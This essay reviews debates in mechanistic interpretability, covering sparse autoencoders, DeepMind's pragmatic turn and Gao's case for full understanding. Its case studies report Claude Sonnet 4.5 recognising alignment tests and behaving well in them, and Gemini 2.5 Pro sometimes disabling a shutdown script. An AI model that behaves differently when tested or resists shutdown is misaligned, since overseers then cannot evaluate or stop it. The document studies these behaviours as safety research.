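In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), a year before the period Potts describes, Olah wrote that his group was concentrating on superposition to lay a foundation for its later goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for having joined the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much of their other work easier.

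Potts accepts that a strong enough theoretical argument might have justified a large investment before there was much evidence, but considers this one shaky because sparsity doesn't determine a unique set of features. For example, if a dictionary contains two copies of one direction, a strength of 2 on one copy gives the same reconstruction as a strength of 1 on each. The usual penalty is also the same, because it adds up the strengths, which total 2 in both cases.

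The record supports Potts's claim that evidence was missing. The charge of irrationality is less convincing, because any single team could reasonably have made this bet. The mistake was that so many teams made it at once, even though probes and steering vectors took far less compute to try.

Some of the measurements researchers did have were also hard to interpret. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team spent months improving reconstruction accuracy, and later admitted they hadn't known how to interpret it. Perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable. Olah and Jermyn had warned against this kind of measure in March 2024, so the episode supports both their case and Potts's.

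Potts's claim about insiders is harder to test. Insiders and outsiders published their main practical comparisons within a few months of each other in early 2025. The Google DeepMind researchers had also seen SAEs fail in their own experiments, so they didn't need to rely on an outsider's results. Still, the team later thanked several people for making its points earlier, including Potts and Stephen Casper, the safety researcher who had listed the community's renamed ideas in 2023. So people both inside and outside the safety community had made these arguments before the team acted on them.

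### The pragmatic turn

Nanda had lost faith in full reverse engineering some months before the December post. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summed up his view of the most ambitious version as "probably dead". In the post, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up this goal. It asked more researchers to work on problems directly relevant to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.

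Their first case study came from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda stressed how simple the remedy was:

new activation = old activation − α × (activation for "you're in a test" − activation for "you are talking to a real user")

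Here α sets the strength of the subtraction. After this subtraction, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda's team warned that the subtracted direction might itself contain something that provokes misbehaviour. They didn't think this had happened here, but wanted researchers to check for it.

The second case study was the team's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal and knew that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down". Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. A chain of thought may not reflect a model's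 actual reasoning, so the effect of changing the prompt is stronger evidence. This result settles the cause only for this model, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

Google DeepMind's team recommends starting a project from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for AGI, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model, such as suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researchers of progress towards the larger goal. A lie detector that reacts only to statements such as "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

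The team allows exploration driven by curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether it has produced a testable insight. It also wants researchers to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought before developing anything more complicated.

The team could judge SAEs more clearly with this approach than with reconstruction scores. Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. When the team asked what SAEs could do, they found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knew the concept. They mention a partial exception from Nguyen and colleagues, who found SAEs better for classifiers that detect personal information, though not on English text alone.

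Much of this would have been familiar to NLP researchers, who had been asking for simple baselines since 2018. The lesson carried over only partly by the standard used here. The team credits Potts, who comes from NLP, as an influence, but says it changed its mind because of its own failures with SAEs.

Proxy tasks differ from NLP's shared tasks, which researchers use to compare many methods on the same data. A proxy task belongs to one project, and its researchers should replace it when it stops tracking their goal. The standards for an explanation also differ. Nanda's team accepts a very incomplete understanding if it solves the problem, while Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

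### The case for full reverse engineering

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI gave his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending the older goal of fully understanding models. He compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break it.

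Gao disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with values simulated from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers have to use easier ones and gradually make them harder.

One sign of progress is that Gao's team can explain a behaviour about as complex as the "Mary" and "John" task with about six neurons and attention channels. The 2022 circuit had 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The comparison favours the newer work because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao thinks the method could probably be extended to existing models.

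One commenter doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter added that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another commenter defended the goal, arguing that developers who optimise a model against a warning signal reward it for evading that signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. That commenter thought a plan could count as promising if it might succeed after ten years of work.

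Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the Google DeepMind team chose its problems. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been badly served by considering only plans likely to work within ten years. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The DeepMind team had already conceded that the most important insights might come from undirected research and that some of the field should pursue it, but expected too many researchers to prefer it.

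*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises keeping interpretability's tools but judging them by a chosen downstream measure. The objection has some force, since a steering vector can pass such a test without anyone learning how the model works. Nanda's team replies that proxy tasks can also test understanding. If researchers claim that one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, they can remove it and see whether the model then complies.

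### Whether isolation helped

Isolation from NLP clearly led mechanistic interpretability researchers to duplicate work and overlook papers. Casper also reported that junior researchers had been advised to read little of the literature, though one person's report can't show how common this was. Nanda's written advice is milder. He tells newcomers to read critically but start experimenting early.

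The main argument for isolation is that it freed newcomers from an unproductive way of working. Olah and Jermyn think training in a mature field can give people the wrong instincts for a new one. Critics also charged that NLP researchers' analyses of models led to little action. The 2024 survey partly supports this, since most respondents thought NLP would still have progressed without interpretability, though more slowly.

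Complaints of this kind apply to both communities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers the charges that interpretability is mere analysis, that it hasn't improved models and that it hasn't made them safer. Potts answers the second charge with examples of improved models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that outperformed its rivals. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

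Potts largely accepts the criticism on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not use circuit analysis. Potts thinks someone responsible for a model's safety should rely on adversarial behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the success story Potts found missing, but its method drew little on reverse engineering.

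The newer community still contributed a lot. Its members asked how attention heads work together and whether a model was hiding a goal. Wiblin describes growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community with interpretability's new popularity. But the community could have pursued new aims and attracted recruits without ignoring ACL papers. The SAE period also weakens the claim that isolation protects variety, because the separate community soon developed a dominant method of its own. Potts often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach.

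A narrower defence is more convincing, though it justifies only separate venues and not leaving earlier work unread. People with a new kind of question may need a few years away from reviewers who expect established measures, because nobody yet knows how to measure success.

### Taste, money and fashion

Funding explains the community's growth better than it explains the choice of methods. Grants brought in newcomers, but there is little evidence that funders preferred SAEs to probes. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the alignment community might turn away from mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its resources. The pragmatic turn was a partial move of that kind. Google DeepMind's team denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google and said it had a lot of autonomy, which outsiders can't easily check.

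Nor does compute explain the popularity of SAEs, because they need so much of it. Potts's estimate for Gemma Scope starts from its reported use of about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, or 6.3 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

6.3 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 175,000 hours

At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the total cost is between $210,000 and $350,000. A shortage of compute would have pushed researchers towards probes. But the high cost helps explain the influence of a few companies, which could train large collections of SAEs that others then used.

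Researchers at three companies with plenty of compute still made different choices in late 2025. The middle row is based on the DeepMind post's description of Jack Lindsey's team.

| Researchers | What guides the work | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's team at Google DeepMind | A problem that matters for AGI safety | Proxy tasks, often from the start |
| Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic | Curiosity about an interesting question or behaviour | Objective tasks, mainly at the end |
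| Gao at OpenAI | The goal of fully understanding a network | Increasingly strict tests of faithfulness |

These differences are the best evidence that taste matters independently of resources, although the companies also differ in their staff, models and management.

Fashion is harder to separate from taste, because people partly learn taste by copying others. A commenter under the DeepMind post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety research problems, blamed the field's direction on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. The commenter offered no evidence beyond the outcome, but Anthropic's influence on what others studied is well documented. Nanda's team had predicted that sparse probes would generalise better, tested the prediction and changed course when it failed. Other researchers may have taken up SAEs because Anthropic did and dropped them because DeepMind did.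 If researchers published the predictions that Nanda advises them to write down, outsiders could tell which of them had changed their minds because of their own results.
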